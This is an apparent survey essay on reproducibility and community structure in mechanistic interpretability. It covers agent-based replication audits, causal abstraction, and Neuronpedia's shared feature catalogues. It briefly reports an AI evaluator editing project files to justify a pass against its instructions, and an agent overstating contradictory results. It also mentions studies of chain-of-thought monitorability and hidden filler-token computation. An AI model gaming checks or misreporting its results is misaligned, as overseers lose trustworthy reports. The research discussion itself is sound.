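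These figures are weaker evidence about published research than they seem. Only ten of the 30 projects were repositories by human researchers. Other AI agents produced the remaining 20, half by repeating known studies and half by exploring open questions. The reproducibility heading also includes checks for duplicated code and for code that doesn't contribute to the project's goal, and a project can fail these even when every reported number is correct.

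The scoring rule was also strict. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. There are ten reproducibility checks, plus one for projects with a demonstration. If a flawless project had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each check in each run, its chance of passing all ten checks three times would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so about 79% of flawless projects would count as failures. The real inflation of the failure rate must be smaller, because the three runs usually agreed. When Bai and colleagues instead used a majority vote of the three runs, more projects passed, and agreement with the human judges rose from just above 80% to 89.4%.

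The human judges recorded 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the judges had missed. If all 51 are real, the judges found 63% of the known problems. But the judges were three of the study's authors, with one judge for each project, and the same people rated the quality of the agent's findings. Some of the 51 may also be differences of opinion, since the agent and the judges agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The averages per project in the study's appendix add up to about 137 extra problems instead of 51, which suggests that the two figures were counted differently.

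The individual examples are more convincing than the totals. One human-written repository, for a method of removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two sets of experiments that its paper reports. Another contained a notebook that would not open because its file was incomplete. One AI agent repeated the John-and-Mary study, found a circuit with a faithfulness of −4.2%, and wrote that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. A reviewer could catch that contradiction by reading closely, but would have to look in the repository to notice missing code.

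Human-written projects passed 78.9% of checks on average, compared with about 75% for the others. Four in ten human-written projects, and all 20 agent-made ones, failed to report error bars or another suitable measure of uncertainty for their main results. The human-written projects came from ten repositories, and nothing indicates that Bai and colleagues chose them at random, so these rates cannot represent the field as a whole.

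### Does the field already correct itself?

A sceptic could say that mechanism research doesn't need more formal replications, because researchers often release their code, others build on it, and mistakes are found when something doesn't work. The group-composition dispute partly supports this view. Two later teams found what the first had missed without anyone commissioning a replication, and Chughtai later helped write the critique of circuit scores. Results that nobody rechecks may also be ones that nobody relies on, in which case replicating them would be a poor use of time.

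Rerunning released code does not test the choices written into it, though. Anyone who reruns the code for the John-and-Mary circuit should get 87% again, and Miller and colleagues learned how much this number depends on those choices by changing them. Some circuits also get more attention than others. Miller and colleagues describe the John-and-Mary circuit as the most studied one in any language model, so informal correction should work best there, but about 20 months still passed before anyone checked its score this thoroughly.

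The follow-up studies each offered something new besides the check. Stander and colleagues proposed a new algorithm, Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation and a way to verify it, and Miller and colleagues released a software library that runs such tests much faster than earlier code. This fits the claim that reviewers reward novelty. Such a system still allows follow-up work to correct errors, but it favours corrections that come with a new idea. A careful study that only confirmed an earlier result would have been harder to publish, although readers also need confirmations to know which results to trust.

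### Cheaper and more visible checks

One remedy is to pay people to replicate studies. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention as an effort to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, ran a fellowship for this purpose in the summer of 2026. Its fellows often had to deal with incomplete code or with settings that differed from those in the paper. Once an experiment works, the group expects most reruns on new models to cost $5,000 or less. It planned to start these reruns in the autumn with one part-time undergraduate. The group says others don't do this work because a rerun is unlikely to become a full publication.

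Many of its targets are behavioural studies. One tests whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning from its chain of thought, and another tests whether models can use meaningless filler words to do extra hidden computation. To repeat these studies, a researcher only needs to prompt the new model and analyse its answers. Repeating an SAE study usually means training a new SAE, so the same budget covers fewer replications, and outsiders can do it only with open-weight models. The fellows also found that writing up the results could take longer than the programming, and the write-up takes about as long for both kinds of study.

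AI agents could do much of the programming. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested a system of that name on 16 recent papers from nine areas of interpretability. Mechanist received only the claim to be tested, without the paper or its code, and had to design and run its own experiment. This is replication, whereas MechEvalAgent mostly does reproduction. Three human experts then rated each attempt:

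| What the experts rated | Mechanist's average score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored about 9–13% higher than Claude Code, which has no special tools for interpretability. This was partly because Mechanist followed the right method. For example, it used the steering technique that one claim required, while Claude Code substituted a different one. On safety topics, Mechanist averaged only 67.4%.

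These percentages rate how well the system carried out the experiments. They don't measure how many of the 16 claims held up, which a reader would need to know to decide whether to trust the original papers. The scoring may also favour agreement, since one criterion is whether the conclusion matches the original paper or gives a plausible reason for differing. The underlying language model may have been trained on some of the papers and so be able to predict their results. Bai and colleagues suspect that this exposure contributed to the glowing conclusion about the circuit that scored −4.2%. They also saw their evaluator edit a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and had to restrict its access.

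Agents can make replication faster. MechEvalAgent took about an hour to check a human-written repository, compared with 3.35 hours for a person, and it can check many at once. A conference could run such an agent on every submission and ask a human to look only at the failures. But agents also make new papers easier to produce, so the number of unchecked results could keep growing unless venues require checks before publication.

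To make checks easier to find and build on, Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing" on a shared platform, where people could attach replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small extensions to a paper at any time after it appears. Practices that prove useful would become guidelines, which the community could keep revising. A third component would record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on, so that if one of these fails, readers could see what else is in doubt.

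For the group-composition networks, such a platform could have displayed the second account next to the first, with a warning for anyone building on either. It might have shown sooner that a test was needed, but it could not have supplied the one Wu and colleagues used. The guidelines could help more with circuit scores. Lan and colleagues cite a 2001 standard for what biologists must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Miller and colleagues have already drawn up much of a comparable list for ablation, covering which parts of the network the researcher replaced, with what values, at which word positions and on which prompts.

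The platform would depend on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be of little use without active participants. Contributors would have to choose, as replicators do now, between checking someone else's claim and writing their own paper. Conferences could ease this conflict by accepting replications based on the quality of the test, regardless of the result, and hiring committees could help by counting replications as publications.

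## The split between academic and industry labs

Conference reviewers and hiring committees have the most power over people who want university careers. Company researchers can post their results on their employer's website, release only part of the work, or keep it private. The results they release reach different readers, often under different names. But the divide doesn't follow employers exactly, because it grew out of two research communities with separate histories.

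### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace one community to natural language processing (NLP). By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

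The other community started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits in image networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Many of the people who followed came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They joined because they thought powerful AI might threaten humanity and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but NLP researchers were already doing similar work on language.

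As the communities met, the term acquired four meanings:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the newer community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models |

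A study that reads grammatical categories off a network's activations without intervening on them is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. Whether it meets the narrow cultural definition depends on who wrote it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers adopted the label partly because students and funders were looking for it. They classify people by background and professional network, not by employer, so university researchers appear in both communities. Their account is well informed but comes from one side, as both had published in the NLP tradition for years. Much of their evidence of friction consists of social media posts.

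### How results get lost

Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed academic publication on principle, fearing that it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. It has since moved into the general machine learning conferences, but as of 2024 it still mostly stayed away from the NLP venues where people worked on the same questions. Lan and colleagues point out that people can delete forum posts and whole chat servers, so some of the early discussions may be lost for good.

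Sharkey and colleagues write that corporations publish more selectively than universities and often have financial conflicts of interest. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that the number of public papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They say DeepMind may have deliberately withheld research for competitive reasons, but it had also taken on Google's Gemini product, which left less time for pure research. Even when a company publishes a result, closed weights and private software can prevent others from repeating the experiment.

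Inconsistent vocabulary is another obstacle. In SAE research, a feature stands for one concept, but machine learning researchers have long used the word for any representation of data that a person designs or a network learns. Barez and colleagues find that people also use "concept" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. This makes it hard to list the relevant papers. For the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many papers that had nothing to do with neural networks, but adding "neural networks" excluded some that did. The final search added "machine learning" instead, which still misses papers by people who don't call their work "mechanistic interpretability".

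These habits affect which earlier work researchers cite. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular introductions often start their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. One, by Neel Nanda, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers complained publicly that newcomers were reinventing their methods.

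### One idea, developed twice

Atticus Geiger and colleagues, one of the groups that used patching in 2020, went on to develop a general test for explanations of neural networks. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an early version from that year, which they applied to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They worked out the theory, called causal abstraction, in 2021 and 2022.

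In causal abstraction, an explanation is a simple program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. Let τ be a translation from the network's activations to the program's values. The explanation is correct if, for every intervention i,

τ(network after i) = program after τ(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the program. Researchers can't try every intervention and usually don't know the translation, τ. The Stanford group therefore replaced an activation with one from another input, made the matching replacement in the program, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. They called this an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching.

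In December 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, published *Causal Scrubbing* on the AI Alignment Forum. Redwood also represented an explanation as a simple program matched to parts of the network and tested it by swapping in activations from other inputs, a technique it called resampling ablation. The post credits the John-and-Mary project as a strong inspiration, and its related work section covers several other methods but not the Stanford papers.

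An example adapted from the post shows how close the methods are. A network receives two numbers and must output yes if either is greater than 3. In the proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a later part combines their results. On the input (5, 0), the network outputs yes because of A.

- **Redwood's test.** Replace A's activation with the one from (8, 6). Since 8 is also greater than 3, the explanation implies that nothing relevant has changed, so the network should still say yes.
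- **Stanford's test.** Replace A's activation with the one from (2, 6). Since 2 is not greater than 3, A should now report no. B still reports no for the original 0, so the network should switch to no.

Redwood's method makes only swaps that should leave the explanation's values unchanged, but it makes many at once. It also gives each route through the network its own copy of the earlier parts, so different routes can carry activations from different inputs. This can expose a false claim about which route the information takes. However, Redwood's method always accepts an explanation in which every step passes on the entire input, because it permits no swaps that could make it fail, whereas Stanford's method can reject it.

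The second invention was also useful. Redwood used it to test explanations of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. A claim about which three attention heads mattered preserved 93% of the network's performance. When the researchers added detailed claims about what those heads computed, the figure fell to 72%, which showed that some details were wrong or missing.

Readers of the post noticed the resemblance to the Stanford work but initially disagreed about how deep it went. One reader, who was developing a third method, came to suspect that it was much the same idea too. A detailed comparison of all three methods followed in June 2023. Geiger et al. (2025), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, used causal abstraction as a common language to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing, SAEs and several other methods.

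The differences between the two tests revealed weaknesses in each, which was one clear benefit of the duplication. But Redwood could have started from two years of existing theory, and other researchers had to learn two vocabularies before they could see the overlap. Since Redwood is not a company, the case is better evidence of a gap between forums and academic venues than between industry and universities.

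### What an outsider can check

Anthropic took up a related question in March 2025, when it published a method for tracing the internal steps by which its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open-weight models. Geiger's article is a useful academic comparison because it also concerns how to explain a network's internal steps, and Redwood's post falls between the two:

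| | Anthropic | Redwood Research | Geiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network studied | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two small transformers | None in particular; the main contribution is theory |
| Main material for outsiders | Code for open-weight models, but not Claude's weights | Pseudocode and detailed results | Formal definitions |
| Review | None by a journal or conference | Public comments after posting | Peer review by a journal |
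| What outsiders can check | Whether the method works on other models | Whether a new implementation gives similar results | Whether the mathematics is correct |

Anthropic's demonstrations use open-weight models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, so checks on them, like the tests of Claude's features on Llama, do not test Claude itself. Peer review would not remove this limit, because a journal's reviewers wouldn't have Claude's weights either. Peer review might have helped Redwood, however. Forum readers pointed out the Stanford papers after publication, and a reviewer who knew those papers could have done so beforehand.

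The three works are too different to show that academic research is generally easier to check. Geiger's article is easy to check because it is mostly mathematics. If a university team studied a closed model in partnership with its developer, its study would be as hard to check as Anthropic's.

### Citations and co-authorship

There is little bibliometric evidence on this split. The main counts cover AI or AI safety in general, so they can't show how often mechanism researchers at companies and those at universities cite each other or write papers together.

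In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) analysed about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They compared the share of papers with both academic and industry authors with the share expected if authors teamed up at random. On their index, where 1 means random mixing, the values were roughly 0.23 to 0.37.

An invented example shows why random mixing is a demanding standard. If 80% of authors work at universities and papers have four authors each, the expected share of mixed papers is

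1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ ≈ 59%

An index of 0.3 would then mean that about 18% of papers are mixed. People mostly write with colleagues from their own institution, so papers shared by two universities would probably also be rarer than chance would predict. The index therefore can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the divide between companies and universities. Language models assigned the affiliations, and in a test on 100 records the three candidate models were right 86% to 91% of the time.

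Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups but don't give a figure. They add that researchers constantly move between universities and companies, and these people can carry ideas with them without writing a joint paper.

Citation data offer only weak evidence of isolation. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 conference papers and found that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another, but estimated this preference at only 2%. Their data end in 2022, before most of the work on SAEs. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which analyzed a citation network of more than 185,000 papers around two NLP conferences, found that researchers outside interpretability often cite work in the field. This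 suggests that interpretability is not isolated within NLP, but the study does not separate companies from universities.

These methods can also miss the most relevant work. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large public database of research, and had to collect them from the company's website. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) excludes research that companies release publicly in forms other than papers. A count based on papers would probably leave out a forum post like Redwood's, however many people used its method.

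When Strauss and colleagues did include Anthropic, they found that other researchers cited its work heavily. After dividing credit among co-authors, they counted the equivalent of 62 Anthropic papers, which averaged 131 citations each, compared with 22 for the six universities. These figures cover all of Anthropic's research on generative AI, but they strongly suggest that publishing on a company website doesn't keep work from being noticed. Anthropic's fame may help, and a lesser-known group could still struggle to find readers that way.

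### Fellowships and meetings

Fellowships can turn a lab's private expertise into tools that outsiders can use. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led the development of a public library that lets people outside the company use its circuit-tracing method. Two Anthropic researchers mentored them. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the online version.

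Other programmes may have strengthened the divide while helping the field to grow. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a key route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning since 2021. If these newcomers learn only from the forums and recent guides, they may never read the older NLP work, though mentors from both communities could prevent this.

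Workshops have brought the communities together. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023, where they discussed the divide, and experienced NLP researchers now often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings. Researchers from universities, non-profits and companies, including Anthropic, also worked together on Barez and colleagues' survey.

Regional conferences can reveal overlaps that a literature search has missed. *NEMI 2025 Notes* (Merck, 2025) describes a New England workshop where Merck presented a poster on how to find the first error in a model's written reasoning, and met Eric Bigelow, whose team at Harvard had done very similar work. They could not compare their results directly, because Merck had analysed whole sentences and the Harvard team individual tokens. Merck also had a long discussion with researchers from Goodfire. This is one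 person's experience, and Merck and Bigelow met only after the work was done, but they could coordinate from then on.

In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic organised "Interpretability: the next 5 years", a meeting for academic and industry researchers, and asked participants to write short discussion papers. Potts, of Stanford, published a draft of one, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), for people who would not be there. Potts urged the field to do deeper theoretical work, improve more models in practice and rely less on AI safety as its purpose. The draft shows that the organisers wanted to hear from academics, but it predates the meeting, so it can't show whether anyone changed their plans as a result.

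### Whether the split is productive

There is a good case for keeping companies and universities different. Companies have large models, engineers and computing power, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that industry has significantly advanced interpretability. Universities can support theory that may take years to become useful, as Stanford did with causal abstraction. Potts wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. Separate groups, like separate software libraries, are also less likely to share the same mistakes.

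But this division of labour works only if the groups learn of each other's results. Some results spread quickly. Saphra and Wiegreffe list more than ten studies that followed within about a year of Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs, several from other companies and independent groups. Older academic work has often had less influence on the newer community. NLP researchers had published on sparse representations by 2018, and Redwood did not mention Stanford's tests in its post even though the papers were public. In these cases, the obstacle was that people didn't know what to look for.

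That problem should be fairly easy to reduce. Authors can list other names for their methods, and conferences can assign reviewers from both communities. Language models can also search for earlier work using a description of what a method does, which helps when the same operation has three names. These steps would not uncover results that a company has never published. To learn about those, universities depend on the company releasing them or on researchers changing jobs, and confidentiality agreements may limit what those researchers can say.

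## Shared feature viewers and collections

A newly trained SAE gives a researcher thousands or millions of features, each an unnamed list of numbers. To find out what a feature responds to, someone has to run a lot of text through the model, and unless they share the results, the next group has to do it again. Neuronpedia does this work once and gives each feature a public page. Companies, university groups and independent researchers all publish features there, so people can view one another's results without installing any software.

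### How a feature page is made

Making a page takes five steps:

1. Run a collection of texts through the model and the SAE, and record how active the feature is on each word.
2. Store the passages in which it was most active. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a common refinement, which is to sort the activations into bands from weak to strong and show a few passages from each.
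3. List the output words that the feature promotes. Each possible next word has its own list of output weights, u, and the feature's direct effect on that word's logit is proportional to the dot product d · u, where d is the feature's direction. This ignores whatever later layers do with the feature.
4. Show the passages, and sometimes the promoted words, to a language model and ask it for a short label.
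5. Test the label by asking a language model to predict from it where the feature is active.

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* sets out one way of doing the last step, which the research group EleutherAI developed. The software takes 100 passages in which the feature is active, ten from each of ten bands of strength, and marks the words that activated it. It takes another 100 passages in which the feature is inactive and marks words at random. A language model then reads the label and decides, for each passage, whether the marked words should activate the feature:

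score = (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected) ÷ 2

Guessing at random gives about 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

A wrong label can still score well. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it scores close to 1 because it matches every active passage and almost no inactive ones, where the randomly marked words are seldom "stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and if half of the active passages contain "won't", it scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. EleutherAI proposed using harder counterexamples, such as passages that activate similar features, which would lower the broad label's score.

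In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its method could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with an open-weight model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Even at the lower prices, it makes little sense for ten groups to label the same dictionary of features.

### One feature with two labels

Feature 5943 in layer 21 of the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 is an example of what these steps produce. It comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word position separately. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input.

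Neuronpedia ran 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each through the model, about 3.1 million tokens. The feature was active on 3.179% of those tokens, or roughly 100,000. The ten words it promotes most are all city names, starting with Nairobi, London and Dublin. The words it suppresses most include code fragments.

The page has two labels, both written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One is "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code", and the other is "cities". Lin (2025) explains the difference in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The older labelling method showed Gemini only the passages with the strongest activations, while the newer one also uses the promoted words and the word after each strong activation. For another feature, the older method produced the label "citation numbers", even with a stronger model. The next word in every passage was "8", so the new label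 is "say 8".

"Cities" is the shorter label, but it describes what feature 5943 does to the output, while the longer one describes the text in which the feature is active. Someone looking for a feature that detects city names could easily pick this one by mistake. The usual scores don't resolve this, because they test labels only against the input. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on function words and punctuation and promoted "her" and "she". "Promotes female pronouns" would describe it well but would help a judge very little in picking out the active passages. Intervening on the feature is a better test of such a label, and Neuronpedia lets users do this by amplifying a feature and checking whether the model's output changes in the way the label describes.

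### From a game to a catalogue

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Visitors could play a game in which they wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This was an early sign that GPT-4's explanations could be improved, at least as measured by a language model's scores.

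Lin ended the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Joseph Bloom, whose SAEs for GPT-2 small were already public, directed Neuronpedia's shift to supporting researchers who worked with SAEs. In March 2024 it opened an API that let their programs fetch features and steer models. A year later Lin released the site's code and data. Until then, Neuronpedia's own engineers had to build the software for each new collaboration, and Lin writes that this did not scale.

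| Date | What Neuronpedia held |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Neurons of one model, with over 10,000 explanations from players |
| March 2025 | Over 4 TB of data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations |
| June 2026 | Over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models in a new viewer |
| November 2026 | Over 5 TB of data, 43 listed models, and a new set of 8.6 million neurons from 9 models |

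The June and November figures for heads and neurons come from Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. The 43 models on Neuronpedia's home page include base and chat versions of the same model, so part of the growth since March 2025 comes from counting these versions separately. The page lists 37 releases and names ten outside organisations: Alibaba, Anthropic, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Fudan University, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI and Stanford. Individual researchers contributed many of the other releases.

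### Public collections of SAEs

Neuronpedia mostly displays dictionaries that others trained. Several large collections come from companies with far more computing power than a typical research group.

| Collection | Trained by | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and later a reasoning model based on it |
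| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| Qwen Scope | Alibaba | Several Qwen models |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* reports that making the second Gemma collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. The stored data is about 22,000 times the size of Neuronpedia's entire catalogue. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* suggests browsing them on Neuronpedia to see how features differ between sizes.

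These releases give everyone access to companies' expensive results, but they also let the companies decide which models are convenient to study. Google trained its dictionaries on Gemma, and Alibaba trained its own on Qwen. Of the 43 models on Neuronpedia's home page, 21 are versions of Gemma and 12 are versions of Qwen.

### Attribution graphs and circuit-tracer

A feature's page shows when the feature is active, but not how it contributes to a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs to show this. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next words, and its arrows show how strongly each node affects later ones.

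To calculate the arrows, the software replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, runs the prompt, and holds fixed both the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalisation steps. The input to each feature t is then a simple sum:

input to t = constant + Σ contribution of s to t

Here s ranges over the words of the prompt, the earlier features and the error nodes, which stand for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each contribution becomes an arrow. The software removes the weakest nodes and arrows, and the researcher groups similar features.

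For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph of Gemma 2 suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, combines Texas with "capital", and arrives at Austin. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) tested this by intervening on the features. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". Lin calls the suppression results strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

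Circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic's fellows released with Decode Research in May 2025, made these graphs available for open-weight models. Hanna and colleagues explain that researchers already had many libraries for training dictionaries, but only one for finding circuits among the features. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so circuit-tracer keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them as needed. This lets it handle models of up to 14 billion weights, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

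Anthropic acknowledges that the library's graphs for Gemma 2 used transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had published ten months earlier. The fellows could therefore apply one company's method to another's model without first training transcoders for it.

### A joint study by five organisations

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* with 15 colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, three groups had written their own software for attribution graphs: the fellows with circuit-tracer, EleutherAI with a library called Attribute, and Goodfire with an internal tool. The paper reports that these tools replicated many of Anthropic's original findings on different models, although some parts of the graphs made no sense and others were missing. The models were much smaller than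 Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the behaviours the groups found were often simpler.

One of the replications checked the method against a known mechanism. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and a 2023 study had traced this to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. The researchers found features that activate just before larger numbers, as they had hoped, and were surprised to also find features for odd and even numbers.

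But some of the most influential features depended little on the starting year. One promoted large numbers regardless, so it would favour "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire selected its features using only the prompt about 1711, while the 2023 study combined many prompts, which could explain part of the difference. The transcoder may also divide the calculation differently from the neurons. The result suggests that the method can find relevant features, but does not establish whether its account of how they work together matches the network's own computation.

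The joint study describes a similar conflict over addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoders cause this discrepancy, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. A graph also explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing a general method. On many prompts, error nodes account for so much of the influence that researchers can't trace the important steps.

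Four teams shared the work of comparing eleven types of transcoder. They judged the transcoders mainly by the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words rather than to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLPs of several later layers, beat single-layer ones of the same total size, but not by a large margin. Extra training brought one altered model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct connection from the MLP's input to its output reduced the transcoder's errors but did not produce better graphs on GPT-2.

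Four months later, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* called such connections "strictly beneficial" and recommended them for attribution graph work. Both findings could be right, since the models differ and a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better graph. Both groups released their transcoders, so anyone can now investigate.

### Papers, corrections and work saved

People outside Decode Research use Neuronpedia. In June 2025 it handled a record 100,000 API calls in a day, and by August users had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs. These numbers are weak evidence of how many researchers rely on it, because one script can make thousands of calls and many of the graphs may be experiments by curious visitors. Published work is better evidence. *Attention-Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* combines Gemma Scope with Neuronpedia's labels to study what attention heads attend to and pass on.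 Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automatically groups the features in Neuronpedia's graphs. The resulting summaries had a replacement score of about 0.54, so nearly half of the influence still came from error nodes.

The shared collections also lead researchers to study the same models, which makes their results easier to compare. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists four sets of features from different researchers, released between July 2024 and October 2025. A researcher can run the same sentence through all four and see whether the same concepts appear in each.

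There are fewer examples of errors caught through the platform. Lin noticed that the old label for feature 5943 was poor and designed a better labelling method, and in November 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels. The joint study found a mistake in the formula behind a widely available function that finds the largest numbers in a list, but the mistake only made the function slightly slower and more accurate than intended. Neither correction changed a published explanation of a model.

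*Not Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes* used data from Neuronpedia in a failed attempt to replicate a method for finding circuits automatically. The researchers might have reached the same conclusion without the shared data, but this is a rare case of the platform supporting a failed replication. It is easier to find new results that depended on shared resources. For example, Circuit-tracer's first graphs of Gemma relied on transcoders that other people had trained, and nearly all later work on those graphs builds on both the tool and the transcoders.

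The joint study gives mixed evidence on duplicated work. Lin says the teams divided up the transcoder experiments partly to avoid repeating one another's work, and eleven types would have been a lot for one group to train and test. Training each transcoder is also demanding. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing a model's activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 TB, even for a Llama model with only a billion weights, so the finished transcoders they released save other groups a good deal of effort. But three groups had written separate software for the same graphs before they began collaborating.

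*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives an unusually direct example of how sharing saves work. The reviewer planned to train a set of "Jacobian lenses", which translate a model's intermediate activations into words, for the models the reviewer's team used most. According to a note in the review, Neuronpedia had already done this.

### Labels without scores

A feature can have a page on Neuronpedia without anyone having checked it. For example, a feature in layer 2 of Gemma 2 is labeled "URLs or website references in the text". An automated request produced the label, and the page shows no score or comments. The label is plausible, since the feature strongly promotes "www", but a visitor can't tell how often it is right. Another feature has three labels from three language models: "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized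 letters" and "names or identifiers". These labels would lead a researcher to different predictions about how the feature responds to a sentence about Paris.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, admit that the labels depend on subjective choices, such as the wording of the prompt and the data that the labelling model sees. EleutherAI found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Scoring every label would help, but Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a low score may result from a problem with the label, the scoring method or the feature. A researcher who searches the catalogue by label may therefore miss a clear feature because a language model described it badly.

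### What the catalogue leaves out

Neuronpedia can most easily display units that are inactive most of the time and have one meaning when active. When OpenAI released a small model for Python code in which most weights are zero, its neurons had one meaning for positive activations and another for negative ones. Lin and colleagues had to design a special page to show both. They also wrote a new labelling method, because the existing ones produced labels like "snippets of code", and warned researchers that nobody had fully validated the release.

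It is unclear whether so much of the catalogue should consist of SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. If this holds widely, researchers could often do without a trained dictionary and the errors it introduces. Neuronpedia can adapt to such changes. In 2026 it added natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into text but sometimes include invented details, and in November it returned to neurons, the units it had started with.

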